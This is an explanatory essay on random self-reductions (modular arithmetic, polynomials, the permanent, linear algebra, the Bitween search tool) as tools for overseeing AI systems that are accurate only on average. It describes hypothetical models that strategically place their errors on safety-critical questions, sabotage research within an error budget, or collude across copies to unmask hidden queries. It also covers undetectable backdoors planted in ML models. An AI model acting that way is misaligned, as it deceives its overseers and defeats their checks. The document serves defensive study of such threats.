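# Why natural-language questions lack the algebraic structure that random self-reductions require

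## What a random self-reduction is and why it matters for overseeing AI

A random self-reduction answers any one question by asking several randomly chosen questions of the same kind and combining the answers. It is useful to anyone who relies on a program that is usually right. A program's average-case performance is how often it succeeds over questions drawn from a stated distribution, and its worst-case performance is how it does on the hardest single question. A program can score 99 per cent on average and still fail every time on one particular input. If the problem has a random self-reduction, a user who cares about that input can still get the right answer from the same program by asking it about other inputs.

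*Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, who used it in 1984 to argue that their encryption scheme was secure. An attacker who could break the scheme on average could use a reduction to solve every case of the underlying mathematical problem, so if that problem is hard in its worst case, the scheme is hard to break on average. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld later used the same implication to repair programs, since a program that is right on average can be used to solve every case. Richard Lipton showed in 1989 that polynomials of low enough degree over a finite field have reductions of this type.

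### Average accuracy and the errors it leaves

Training gives an AI system average-case performance. Developers adjust the system on examples until it does well over its training distribution, and theorems about the result usually hold only on average over that distribution. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an alignment research agenda that relies on such theorems. The institute's Alignment Team calls them asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will meet some specification given enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. The team says it is far from a finished safety argument of this kind. Even if the known obstacles were removed, it expects a guaranteed success rate of 1 − ε, where ε (epsilon) is a small error tolerance. Learning theory normally treats the failures within ε as scattered at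 random over the data, but the team writes that the worst case for safety is a model advanced enough to "strategically control the failures".

If ε is one in a thousand, a system that answers a million questions gets about a thousand wrong. If those errors are random, most of them concern nothing important. But a system that chose its errors could also satisfy the theorem while giving its thousand false answers to questions such as whether a new model is safe to release.

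*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could use a guarantee like this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge, or a model that simulates one, and the winner gets the reward. The system in the sketch is a research agent inside an AI company. It works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The developer has to defend four claims: that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, that at such an equilibrium the system errs in at most a small fraction of cases, that continued training during deployment keeps the error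 rate below ε, and that a system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The placement of errors matters for the last claim. Nobody knows where the judges' blind spots are, so Buhl and colleagues assume that every error has the worst possible result. They then argue that sabotaging a piece of research would take more bad actions within one run than the error rate allows. If an agent takes 2,000 actions and errs on one in a thousand, it makes about two bad actions. That is enough to sabotage the research if sabotage takes one bad action, but not if it takes fifty.

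The argument therefore needs what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, where a few decisions can do only a little damage. If ρ bounds the loss from any single decision and k is the delay before the next retraining, then ρk must be small compared with the total value at stake. Buhl and colleagues say that their sketch works only in such settings and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in one. UK AISI lists this gap as an open problem. On its *Learning Theory* research page, it notes that training during deployment gives only an average-case bound, so single errors could still occur, and asks whether there are ways to restrict what a system can do in the remaining ε of cases.

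Asking an AI system the same question several times and taking the majority answer helps with random errors, which cancel out across attempts, but not with systematic errors, which recur each time. UK AISI suggests something similar, averaging over many outputs so that nobody acts on any single response. Human judges also make systematic errors. In its *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda, UK AISI describes their biases as highly correlated over time and between judges, so a panel of five may be little better than one. An AI system's errors can also be correlated without any scheming. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a critique of the plan to hand alignment research to AI agents, argues that much of that research has no clear criteria of success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. The output will then contain undetected errors even if no agent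 intends sabotage.

The protection that a bound on human error gives also depends on which distribution of questions the bound refers to. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, UK AISI assumes that human judges are wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions under some distribution μ, without anyone knowing which ones. If μ is the distribution of questions that people normally receive, the assumption may be reasonable and still give no protection, because the debaters choose the questions that reach the judge and could steer toward strange ones that judges almost always get wrong. UK AISI proposes letting the debater who argues against a claim (Bob) overwrite the human answers on any set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, his opponent Alice wins only if her argument survives every such change.

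A commenter under the post objected that this may be far too harsh. Suppose the question is whether a particular program ever halts, and the human judge is replaced with a device that always answers such questions correctly. Only a tiny share of the device's possible answers bear on that program, so Bob can overwrite all of them and stay within his limit. Alice then loses unless she can work out on her own whether the program halts.

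The objection depends on all the evidence relevant to a question being in a small part of the domain. If the question has a random self-reduction, the evidence is spread over the whole domain, so corrupting a small part can't destroy it.

### The definition

Erata and colleagues give a formal definition, adapted from Lipton and from Oded Goldreich. Let X be a set of questions, Y a set of answers, and f the function that assigns each question its correct answer. Let R be a set from which to draw randomness. A random self-reduction for f consists of query functions q₁, …, qₖ and a recovery rule p. Each query function takes the original question x and a random element r of R and returns a question in X, which is called a query. The recovery rule takes x, r and the k answers and returns an answer in Y. Two conditions must hold:

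- For every x, if r is uniform over R, then each query qᵢ(x, r) is uniform over X.
- For every x and every r, f(x) = p(x, r, f(q₁(x, r)), …, f(qₖ(x, r))).

The uniformity condition concerns only the marginal distribution of each query, meaning its distribution considered apart from the other queries. The queries may depend on one another to any degree.

This condition is enough to bound the chance of a wrong result. Suppose a program gives wrong answers on a fraction ε of X. Each query is uniform, so it has probability ε of being an input the program gets wrong. The chance that at least one of the k queries is such an input is at most kε, however the queries depend on one another. If none is, every answer is right and the recovery rule returns f(x). The bound holds for every x, including one on which the program always fails, and for every placement of the errors, including one chosen by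 an adversary, provided the adversary chose it before r was drawn.

### An example modulo 101

Let f(x) = 7x mod 101, the remainder when 7x is divided by 101, where x is a whole number from 0 to 100. Then f(30) = 210 − 202 = 8. Suppose a program P computes f correctly on 100 of the 101 inputs but returns 50 for x = 30. If we ask P for f(30) a thousand times, it returns 50 every time, so a majority vote makes the wrong answer look more certain.

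The reduction draws r at random from 0 to 100, queries P at x + r and at r (adding modulo 101), and subtracts the second answer from the first. This works because 7(x + r) − 7r = 7x. With x = 30 and r = 45, the queries are 75 and 45. The first answer is 525 − 505 = 20 and the second is 315 − 303 = 12. The difference is 8, which is correct, and P never evaluated the input on which it fails.

The method fails only when one of the queries is 30, which happens at r = 0, where x + r = 30, and at r = 30. The other 99 of the 101 choices of r give the right answer. Repeating the procedure with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer reduces the error quickly, because the result is wrong only if more than half of the independent runs fail. One run fails about 2 per cent of the time, a vote of three about once in 860, and a vote of five about once in 13,000.

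The reduction gives inputs that P handled correctly a small chance of failure. At x = 50, for example, it fails when r = 81 or r = 30. P alone always failed on one input and never on the other hundred. With the reduction, every input has a 2-in-101 chance of failure except x = 0, where the two queries coincide and the error cancels. By turning a systematic error into a random one, the reduction makes it possible to remove the error by voting.

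Each bad input spoils at most two choices of r. With 25 bad inputs, wherever they are, at most 50 of the 101 choices fail, so a long enough vote still gives the right answer at every x. An adversary would have to corrupt at least 26 inputs, about a quarter of the domain, to make the final answer wrong at even one x.

The guarantee assumes that the answer to one query doesn't depend on the other query. Each of x + r and r looks random alone, but their difference is always x, so a system that saw both could work out the real question. Erata and colleagues describe a use of reductions that makes this assumption explicit. A weak device sends one query to each of two powerful computers. The computers do not communicate, so neither learns which input the device cares about. An overseer who put both queries to one AI system with a memory would lose that protection, and a system that chose when to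 fail could base that choice on x.

One also has to know that ε is small. For functions like this one, a tester can check this without an answer key by testing whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y) for random x and y. A program that computed 8x would also pass, so the tester must check the multiplier separately. Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003) explains how Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld combined a tester, which judges whether a program is good enough to repair, with a corrector, which repairs it. Each is reliable with probability 1 − β, for a β the user picks. Another commenter on UK AISI's post about human error asked how anyone could measure ε for questions that have no source of true answers. The replies offered two suggestions but no tester: spending more on the human answers gives some information about ε if one knows μ, and in practice one might raise ε until the method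 stops being useful and then lower it.

### Four requirements

Every later case has to meet the same four requirements.

1. **A domain that can be sampled.** There is a definite set of questions with a stated distribution, and a practical way to draw from it.
2. **Typical queries.** Each query, taken alone, looks like a typical question from that distribution, whatever the original question was.
3. **Exact recovery.** If the answers to the queries are right, the recovery rule always gives the right answer to the original.
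4. **Cheap recovery.** Making the queries and combining the answers costs less than answering the original question directly.

The formal definition doesn't limit how much computation the recovery rule may use, which makes it too easy to satisfy. Because the rule receives x as an input, it could ignore the queries and compute f(x) itself. This would count as a valid reduction, but it wouldn't help someone who turned to the program because f was too hard to compute. An overseer using such a reduction would have to work out the answer without the AI's help.

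For AI systems, the queries must be typical of the distribution on which someone has measured the system's accuracy, which is almost never uniform. Erata and colleagues mention a version with an arbitrary distribution μ but do not pursue it. The queries need not match μ exactly. If no question is more than c times as likely to come up as a query as it is under μ, then each query hits an error with probability at most cε. With ε at 1 per cent and c at 10, at least one of two queries gets a wrong answer up to 20 per cent of the time, which a majority vote over repeated runs can still correct. With c at 1,000, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. A question that is much rarer under the training distribution than under the process that produced it is off-distribution, and average accuracy gives no assurance for such questions.

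A reduction can also be approximate. Erata and colleagues define one in which the recovery rule may fail for a fraction ρ of the random draws, and may fail more often than that on a fraction ξ of the original questions. If ρ is small, repeating the process with fresh draws and taking a vote corrects the first kind of failure. But allowing for ξ brings back the problem the reduction was meant to solve, because the questions in that fraction may be the ones that matter.

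### Why a group supplies most of this

A group is a set with an operation, such as addition modulo 101, in which every step can be undone. Call a group on the questions compatible with f if the answers form a group too and f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for all x and r. The function 7x mod 101 has this property, and the property yields three of the requirements together:

- A finite group has a uniform distribution, and in the usual cases drawing from it is as easy as picking a random number.
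- For a fixed x, two different values of r can never give the same x + r, because subtracting x would bring back the same r. So as r runs through the whole group, x + r hits every element exactly once, and the query is uniform whatever x was.
- Compatibility gives f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x), with no exceptions.

The method depends mainly on being able to undo the addition. An operation that cannot be undone, such as taking the larger of two numbers, would not hide x. If x = 30, the larger of x and a random r is 30 whenever r is 30 or less, so the query reveals x for 31 of the 101 choices of r. The query can also never be below 30.

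A group structure does not guarantee that recovering the answer takes much less work than computing it directly. In the toy example the saving is slight, since multiplying by 7 is hardly harder than the addition and subtraction that replace it. The saving is substantial for the discrete logarithm, on which some encryption schemes rest. Here a question is a number x, and the answer is the exponent k for which gᵏ = x, where g is a fixed number. Raising g to a power is easy even for numbers hundreds of digits long, but nobody has published an efficient method for finding the exponent on an ordinary computer. To hide x, the user multiplies it by g raised to a random power B, asks for the logarithm of the product, and subtracts B from the answer. For example, suppose we work modulo 101 with g = 2, x = 8 and B = 7. Since 2⁷ leaves remainder 27, the query is 8 × 27 = 216, which leaves 14. The logarithm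 of 14 is 10, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves 14, and 10 − 7 = 3 is the logarithm of 8. The user makes one query and computes only an exponentiation, a multiplication and a subtraction.

The group structure behind a reduction is not always obvious from its formula. Erata and colleagues built software that searches for reductions automatically, and it found one for the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which neural networks use to map a number into the range from 0 to 1. The rule recovers σ(x) from σ(x + r) and σ(r). If σ(x) is read as a probability, the corresponding odds are eˣ, so the odds for x + r are the odds for x times the odds for r. The rule divides the odds for x + r by the odds for r and converts the result back to a probability. This identity is exact, but the queries can't be uniformly random over the real line, which has no uniform distribution. On a bounded interval, adding r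 can push a number out of the interval, whereas addition modulo 101 would wrap around.

On a benchmark of 80 functions, the same software found reductions for 43 when limited to a few standard queries such as x + r and x − r. It found reductions for 64 when a language model proposed new kinds of query, though it was still searching for algebraic reductions. The functions are arithmetic, exponential, trigonometric and the like, and the extensions beyond ordinary numbers are to matrices, quaternions and other algebraic systems.

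A function that lacks a random self-reduction might still have a self-corrector that repairs faulty programs for computing it. Feigenbaum, Fortnow and Naik (1994) observed in *Two Remarks on Self-Correctability versus Random-Self-Reducibility* that every function with a random self-reduction has a self-corrector, and that all the self-correctors known at the time used some form of random self-reduction. They considered it an important open question whether the two properties are equivalent.

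Paraphrasing, or rewording a question while trying to keep its meaning, fits the definition as a special case with one query and a recovery rule that copies the answer. Anyone who asks a chatbot a question in several wordings and takes the most common reply is using it. Copying takes almost no computation, and it is exact if the rewording keeps the correct answer unchanged. But an exact paraphrase cannot also be uniformly distributed over all questions unless every question has the same answer, because the query could then be any question. The reduction for the discrete logarithm can use uniform queries because its recovery rule subtracts what the randomisation added to the answer. Paraphrasing has no such correction, so its queries have to share the original question's answer, and it helps only against errors that depend on the wording.

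## Polynomials and the permanent: questions that can be fully randomised

The reduction for 7x mod 101 works because f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and few functions have that property. Squaring lacks it because (x + r)² contains the cross term 2xr, so subtracting r² doesn't give x². But squaring is a polynomial, and polynomials have another property that makes a reduction possible. A polynomial is an expression that combines variables and constants by addition and multiplication. Its degree d is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats, so x²y + 3y has degree 3. Along any straight line, a polynomial of degree d becomes a polynomial of degree at most d in one variable, the position t on the line. Its values at any d + 1 points on the line determine the rest, just as two points determine a straight line.

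Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, call the reduction that follows from this the "low-degree polynomial trick". They credit the construction to Beaver and Feigenbaum, who described it in terms of arithmetic circuits, and say that Lipton was the first to state it for polynomials. Let f be a polynomial of degree d over a finite field, and let x be the input, a list of field elements. The reduction has three steps:

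1. Draw a random list r of the same length as x. The points x + tr, as t varies, form a line through x in a random direction.
2. Choose d + 1 different nonzero values of t and ask the program for f at each of the points x + tr.
3. Find the polynomial G(t) of degree at most d that passes through the answers. Its value at t = 0 is f(x).

The third step, interpolation, computes a weighted sum of the answers. The weight on the answer at tᵢ is the product of tⱼ/(tⱼ − tᵢ) over all the other chosen values tⱼ. The weights depend only on the chosen values of t, so they are the same for every polynomial of degree d and every input. The field needs at least d + 2 elements, because interpolation uses d + 1 distinct values of t and none can be 0, which would query the original input.

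### The permanent of a 2 × 2 matrix

Lipton pointed out that the method applies to the permanent, a number calculated from a square matrix (a grid of numbers). The permanent is the sum of all the products formed by multiplying one entry from each row, with no two in the same column. If rows stand for workers and columns for jobs, with a 1 where a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, the permanent counts the ways of filling every job. The determinant has the same products but subtracts half of them, which makes it quick to calculate. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the permanent. A 30 × 30 matrix has about 2.7 × 10³² products, and even with the best known methods, the number of steps roughly doubles with each added row.

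The permanent of an n × n matrix is a polynomial of degree n in its entries. For example, the matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has permanent 1·4 + 2·3 = 10 modulo 11. We can get this value from a program without asking about A by drawing a random matrix R, say with rows (5, 1) and (2, 7), and asking for the permanent of A + tR at nonzero values of t. This permanent is a polynomial of degree 2 in t, so three queries are enough.

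| t | A + tR, modulo 11 | Permanent, modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rows (6, 3) and (5, 0) | 6·0 + 3·5 = 15, which leaves 4 |
| 2 | rows (0, 4) and (7, 7) | 0·7 + 4·7 = 28, which leaves 6 |
| 3 | rows (5, 5) and (9, 3) | 5·3 + 5·9 = 60, which leaves 5 |

For t = 1, 2 and 3 the interpolation weights are 3, −3 and 1. The weighted sum is 3·4 − 3·6 + 5 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11, the permanent of A. This is the constant term of the permanent of A + tR, which is 10 + t + 4t² modulo 11.

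Each step uses a property of the field. Because the field is finite, a user can draw a uniformly random matrix by picking four random numbers from 0 to 10. The permanent of A + tR can be expanded into a polynomial in t using only the usual rules for adding and multiplying. Computing the weights requires dividing by differences between the chosen values of t, such as 1 − 2 and 1 − 3, and a field allows division by anything except zero.

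The most important division is by t, because it makes the queries uniform. For a fixed A and t = 2, the query A + 2R equals any given matrix B for exactly one R, namely (B − A)/2. (Modulo 11, dividing by 2 means multiplying by 6, since 2·6 = 12 leaves remainder 1.) The query is therefore equally likely to be any of the 11⁴ = 14,641 possible matrices, whatever A is.

This fails modulo 12, because 12 is not prime and division by 2 is impossible. Doubling a number modulo 12 always gives an even number, so A + 2R has odd entries exactly where A does. The query at t = 2 therefore always falls in one sixteenth of the possible matrices, and A determines which sixteenth. A program that is wrong on a sixteenth of its inputs could get that query wrong every time. The recovery rule still works in this example, since the three permanents are 9, 10 and 1 modulo 12, and 3·9 − 3·10 + 1 = −2, which is 10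 modulo 12. But the user no longer has a guarantee that the program is usually right on the questions it receives.

The reduction also takes little computation. For a 30 × 30 matrix, the user prepares 31 queries of 900 entries each, using fewer than 30,000 multiplications and as many additions. The user then adds up 31 weighted answers.

The queries do not look like the questions people start with, though. A table of workers and jobs contains only zeros and ones, and only about one in 10⁷⁴ of the 10 × 10 matrices modulo 11 has that form. If a developer trained and tested a program on job tables, nearly every query would be off-distribution. The reduction helps only if the program is accurate on uniformly random matrices.

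The queries also hide A only from a system that sees just one of them. Any two reveal A; for example, 2(A + R) − (A + 2R) = A. Feigenbaum and Fortnow describe schemes that keep the question secret even if several machines pool their queries. For polynomials, one way to do this is to replace the line with a curve. If the user draws a second random matrix S and asks about A + tR + t²S, any two queries are independent and uniformly random. The permanent is then a polynomial of degree 4 in t, so the 2 × 2 example needs five queries instead of three. An overseer who suspected that two copies of an AI system were sharing their queries would need something like this.

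### How many errors the reduction can absorb

If a program is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that any of d + 1 uniform queries hits an error is at most (d + 1)ε. For the 2 × 2 permanent with ε at 1 per cent, this bound is 3 per cent. A program that always failed on A, and only on A, would spoil the calculation only when R is all zeros, which happens with probability 1 in 14,641.

The bound gets worse as the degree grows. A 20 × 20 permanent takes 21 queries, so ε must be below 1/42, or about 2.4 per cent, for the bound to guarantee that a majority vote over repeated runs will work. *Sampling and the complexity of nature* (2020) begins with an error rate of 1/(3n), which gives a failure chance of about one third, and then improves on that rate using techniques from error-correcting codes.

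The improvement comes from asking more questions than interpolation needs. In the 2 × 2 example, the user could query all ten nonzero values of t. If three of the ten answers are wrong, the true polynomial matches the other seven. Any other polynomial of degree 2 that matched seven answers would agree with the true one at four or more points, but two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at two points at most. So only the true polynomial fits seven answers, and the user can find it without knowing which answers were wrong. Reed–Solomon codes, which correct errors in reading scratched CDs, use the same principle, and there are fast algorithms for finding the polynomial.

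With enough extra queries, decoding succeeds whenever clearly fewer than half of the answers on a line are wrong. If ε is somewhat below a quarter, most random lines meet this condition, so a majority vote over several lines gives the right answer. The error rate that the method can tolerate therefore no longer depends on n. *Contracting projected entangled pair states is average-case hard* (2018) states Lipton's theorem in this form: for a large enough prime, a program that is right on slightly more than three quarters of random matrices can be used to calculate the permanent of every matrix. More elaborate decoding works for large primes even when the program is right on only a small fraction of matrices.

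The answers have to be exact. For a polynomial of degree 20 with queries at t = 1 to 21, the absolute values of the interpolation weights sum to about two million. This does no harm modulo a prime, because each answer is either right or wrong and the decoding handles the wrong ones. With real numbers and approximate answers, an error of one thousandth in each answer could grow to about 2,000 in the result. *The Computational Complexity of Linear Optics* (2010) argues that the usual interpolation cannot recover permanents from approximate answers if a conjecture about the distribution of permanents of random matrices is true. According to *Average-Case Hardness of Parity Problems* (2025), reductions for counting problems likewise "rely crucially on the exact answers".

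### What a reduction leaves fixed

Questions about the permanent can be almost fully randomised, since the whole matrix changes and only its size and the prime stay the same. The reduction for the discrete logarithm keeps more of the question fixed. In the earlier example, every query is about powers of 2 modulo 101, like the original question. The reduction shows that no x in this group is harder than a typical x, but it gives no information about other groups, some of which are much easier. For example, when the modulus is a prime p and p − 1 has only small prime factors, a well-known shortcut splits the problem into small pieces. If a program fails throughout one group, randomising x inside that group won't help.

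The discrete logarithm is the more convenient of the two in one respect, because anyone can check a proposed logarithm by raising the base to that power. The user therefore doesn't need a majority vote. Even if the program is right for only one x in a thousand, the user can keep drawing new random powers until an answer passes the check, which takes about a thousand attempts on average.

Researchers in linear algebra are still working out how much of a question they can randomise efficiently. Asadi, Hirahara and Shimizu (2026), in *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems*, study calculating Mx, where M is a fixed n × n matrix and x is a list of n numbers. Each entry of the result has degree 1 in x. The user can therefore ask a program for Mr and M(x − r), with a random r, and add the answers. If the program is right on more than three quarters of inputs, both answers are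 right more than half the time, and a majority vote over repeated trials with new r gives the correct result.

If the program is right on less than three quarters of inputs, its answers may not contain enough information to recover Mx. Asadi and colleagues give the example of a matrix with an unknown first row and zeros everywhere else. A program that always returns zeros is right whenever the first entry of Mx is zero, which modulo 2 is true for half of all x. This holds for every nonzero first row, so the program's answers don't reveal the row. The reduction therefore has to read M itself, in fewer than the roughly n² steps that direct multiplication takes. Hirahara and Shimizu proved that over small fields an ordinary computer cannot do this without extra information about the matrix and the program that was prepared in advance. Asadi and colleagues show that a quantum computer can, in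 roughly n^(4/3) steps when the program is fast. The best earlier quantum method took about n^(3/2).

Couteau, Melissaris and Sajith (2026), in *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, try to randomise the matrix as well. Their problem is to find the x for which Mx = y, given M and y. To hide y, the user draws a random z and replaces y with y + Mz. The new system has the solution x + z, so the user subtracts z to recover x. This takes about n² steps. One could hide M by multiplying both sides by a random invertible matrix, which leaves the solution unchanged. This would meet every requirement of the reduction except speed, because it takes a full matrix multiplication, and the fastest known methods solve the whole system in about the same time.

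Couteau and colleagues instead change M a little at a time. Each step of their random walk adds a simple matrix made from two random lists of numbers, takes about n² operations and keeps the solution the same. From almost any starting matrix, the walk soon reaches one the program can solve. This turns a program that solves a small fraction of random systems into one that solves every system, with any right-hand side, except for a fraction of matrices that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n.

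This reduction is still approximate, and it does not help a user whose matrix is among the exceptions. Couteau and colleagues describe finding a reduction that covers every matrix as the main open problem of their work. They do get full worst-case results for matrix multiplication, where each entry of the output has degree 2, and they attribute the difference to linear systems lacking such "low-degree" structure. The entries of a solution to a linear system are ratios of determinants, whose degree grows with n. Interpolation would need more than n queries of at least n² steps each, or over n³ steps in total, whereas solving the system directly takes about n^2.37.

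### Searching for reductions by computer

People found all of these reductions by working through the algebra of one problem at a time. At ICML in 2026, Erata and colleagues presented Bitween, software that searches for such reductions. Given a program that computes some function, Bitween picks about 30 random pairs x and r, usually between −10 and 10, and runs the program at x, r, x + r, x − r and x·r for each pair. It then multiplies the results together in every combination up to degree 2 or 3 and uses linear regression to find a weighted sum of these products that equals the function's value on every sample. After each fit, it drops the products with very small weights and fits again. Finally, it rounds the remaining weights to simple fractions. For the function eˣ, this gives f(x + r) = f(x)·f(r).

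A relation that fits 30 samples can still be false. Bitween therefore moves all the terms to one side of the equation, substitutes the function's formula, and has SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, try to simplify the result to zero. Across the 80 functions in the benchmark, the regression version proposed 133 relations. The 87 that passed this check gave reductions for 43 functions.

The version that solved 64 functions adds a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, which can propose queries and call the regression and the SymPy check as tools. When a proposal fails, the check returns the leftover expression, and subtracting it often turns the proposal into a true relation. Without the tools, the same model found reductions for 64 per cent of the functions, and 172 of its 711 proposals failed the check. With them, it found reductions for 80 per cent, and 26 of 1,654 proposals failed. Erata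 and colleagues checked the 1,628 verified relations by hand and counted 793 as reductions. They discarded the rest as trivial, redundant or not reductions at all, and say that they may have missed some.

SymPy confirms that the recovery rule is exact, but it doesn't test whether the queries are uniform. For e^(x²), where regression alone found nothing, the language model found the identity f(x)·f(r) = f(√(x² + r²)). The user would recover f(x) by dividing the program's value at √(x² + r²) by its value at r. But √(x² + r²) is never smaller than |x|. If x = 5, that query is always 5 or more, so a program that failed on every input from 5 upwards could never be used to recover f(5). The identity may still be useful for testing a program, but it doesn't protect against errors in the worst places. The success rate of 64 out of 80 is therefore a count of exact identities that the team accepted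 by hand, and some of them lack the guarantee that makes random self-reductions valuable.

This version left 16 functions unsolved, including five of the six inverse trigonometric and hyperbolic functions, three logarithmic ones, and GELU, swish and leaky ReLU, which neural networks use in the same role as the sigmoid. Other versions of the software solved six of the 16, and language models working without its tools solved two more, arcsine and logit. The remaining eight are arccos, arcsinh, arccosh, arctanh, leaky ReLU, GELU, xˣ and sin(eˣ).

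Some of these failures come from the search, not from the functions. The software found the addition rule for tanh, which expresses tanh(x + r) in terms of tanh(x) and tanh(r). Inverting this rule gives the textbook identity arctanh(x) + arctanh(r) = arctanh((x + r)/(1 + xr)), but no version of Bitween found a reduction for arctanh. The base-2 logarithm obeys the same rule as the natural logarithm, for which the language model found 26 reductions, but all 11 relations the model proposed for base 2 failed the automatic check. Erata and colleagues warn that finding no reduction doesn't show that none exists.

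They also tried 17 functions of more complicated objects, including 2 × 2 matrices and quaternions, four-part numbers that engineers use to describe rotations. The software needed no changes, because it can treat a 2 × 2 matrix or a quaternion as a list of four ordinary numbers. The language model found reductions for all 17 functions, and regression alone found them for 11. Where a function took two objects, such as two vectors, the reductions often randomised only one, much as the reduction for Mx randomises x but not M.

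Language models can already find reductions that specialists had missed, at least in fields where a proof or a symbolic check catches the wrong ones. Asadi and colleagues disclose that ChatGPT 5.5 suggested the algorithm and the proof strategy behind their main theorem, which they then checked, developed and simplified. Erata and colleagues provide a weaker example. They believe that their rule for the sigmoid was the first, but it is the rule for the exponential function in another form, and it lay within a set of possible rules that they had chosen in advance. Neither these discoveries nor the lack of a known reduction for English settles whether English has one. Better evidence comes from what such a search needs before it can start.

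Bitween draws its inputs uniformly from a set in which x + r is another input. Nobody has defined a sum of "Is this bridge safe?" and "Did it rain in Lagos yesterday?" that is itself a question. One could number the letters and add random letters modulo 26, which is how a one-time pad encrypts a message. The result is uniformly random whatever the original question was, but it is almost always gibberish, with no correct answer that could be used to recover the answer to the original question.

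The regression needs outputs that it can add and multiply. A user could write yes and no as 1 and 0, but most answers in English are sentences. The symbolic check also needs a formula. SymPy can confirm the rule for the sigmoid because a short expression defines the sigmoid at every input, but no expression gives the correct answer to every English question. Someone who noticed a pattern in the answers to 30 questions could only test it on more questions. About a third of the relations that regression proposed fitted their samples and then failed the symbolic check. A few of those may be true relations that SymPy couldn't prove, but in English no such check would reject the false ones. A pattern that passed every test would still have only a good average record, which the user already had from the AI system.

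## Linear predictors on a bounded region: removing planted errors from a trained model

Many of the questions people put to trained models are lists of ordinary numbers, rather than elements of a finite field or English sentences. A model that predicts house prices, for example, takes numbers such as floor area and age. These can be added and subtracted, so part of the algebra is available, but the inputs fill only a limited region, since no house has a negative floor area. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) works out how much of a random self-reduction is still possible with such inputs.

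### Errors that nobody can find

Their example is a tax authority that buys a model to decide which tax filings a human should audit. The model is right on 90 per cent of randomly chosen filings. The company that built it may still have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that lets the company control the output on inputs of its choice. The model might never flag people on a secret list. Or the company might charge tax evaders for a tiny edit to a filing, such as a different abbreviation in the street address, that changes the verdict from fraud to honest.

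Searching for the backdoor may be hopeless. In 2022 Goldwasser and three co-authors proved that an attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor that no feasible test can detect unless the tester can also break standard encryption. The 2024 paper therefore tries to remove backdoors without looking for them. It compares this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

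They define a backdoor very broadly. For any task, many different functions have a low average error, and a backdoor is any procedure that picks one of these functions adversarially. A defence is secure if its output is nearly the same whichever of them the attacker supplied. The defence must also be accurate on average, and it must use fewer resources than training a new model from labelled examples (inputs paired with their true answers). Otherwise the defender could discard the suspect model and train a new one.

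### Why asking at u and x − u fails

Suppose the true answers closely follow a linear rule h, which multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds the results. We ignore any added constant for now. Suppose also that the inputs are spread uniformly over a bounded region that is convex, meaning it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Since h(u) + h(x − u) = h(x), we could try to copy the modulo-101 example by drawing u at random, asking the model about u and x − u, and adding its answers.

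The query u is uniform over the region, but x − u is not. Suppose the region is the interval from 0 to 1 and x is 0.1. Then x − u lies between −0.9 and 0.1. With probability 0.9 it is negative and therefore outside the region, where nobody has measured the model's accuracy. Otherwise it lies between 0 and 0.1. An attacker who wants to control the answer at 0.1 can corrupt the model's answers on that tenth of the region and leave the rest unchanged.

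This gets worse as the number of dimensions (the numbers in each input) grows. The unit ball in 100 dimensions contains every point within distance 1 of the centre. If x is on its surface, the chance that x − u lies inside the ball is less than one in a million.

Wrapping inputs around to keep them in the region doesn't help, because it changes the output of a real-valued rule. Moving −0.3 to 0.7, for example, changes the output by the rule's slope, which the defender doesn't know. In arithmetic modulo 101, wrapping leaves the result unchanged, because adding 101 to the input of 7x adds 707 to the output, which is a multiple of 101.

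Discrete domains can have the same problem. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (2024) studies linear functions of lists of zeros and ones. Subtracting (1, 0) from (0, 1) gives (−1, 1), which is outside this domain. The first study of local correction on it, in 2020, reached a mainly negative result. The 2024 paper constructs correction algorithms for functions whose values lie in a commutative group.

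### Two random points on a line with x

Goldwasser and colleagues replace x − u with a point chosen in a different way. Let n be the number of dimensions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a point v uniformly from the region, and let r be its distance from x.
2. Follow the straight line from x through v until it reaches the boundary, and let t be the length of that segment.
3. Pick a second point w on the segment, at a distance r′ from x drawn at random from 0 to t, with probability density proportional to the distance raised to the power n − 1.
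4. Ask the model about v and w, and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x. The result is (r·f(w) − r′·f(v)) / (r − r′), where f is the model.

For example, let the region again be the numbers from 0 to 1, with h(x) = 20x + 5 and x = 0.1. If v = 0.7 and w = 0.4, their distances from x are 0.6 and 0.3, and the correct answers are 19 and 13. The formula gives (0.6 × 13 − 0.3 × 19) / 0.3 = 7, which equals h(0.1) even though h has a constant term.

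In the third step, choosing w uniformly along the segment works only in one dimension, where the density is uniform. If x is the centre of a ball in ten dimensions, for example, a uniform choice would put w within half the radius of the centre half the time, although that inner ball holds only 1/1,024 of the volume. An attacker could corrupt the inner ball with almost no loss of average accuracy and spoil half the queries.

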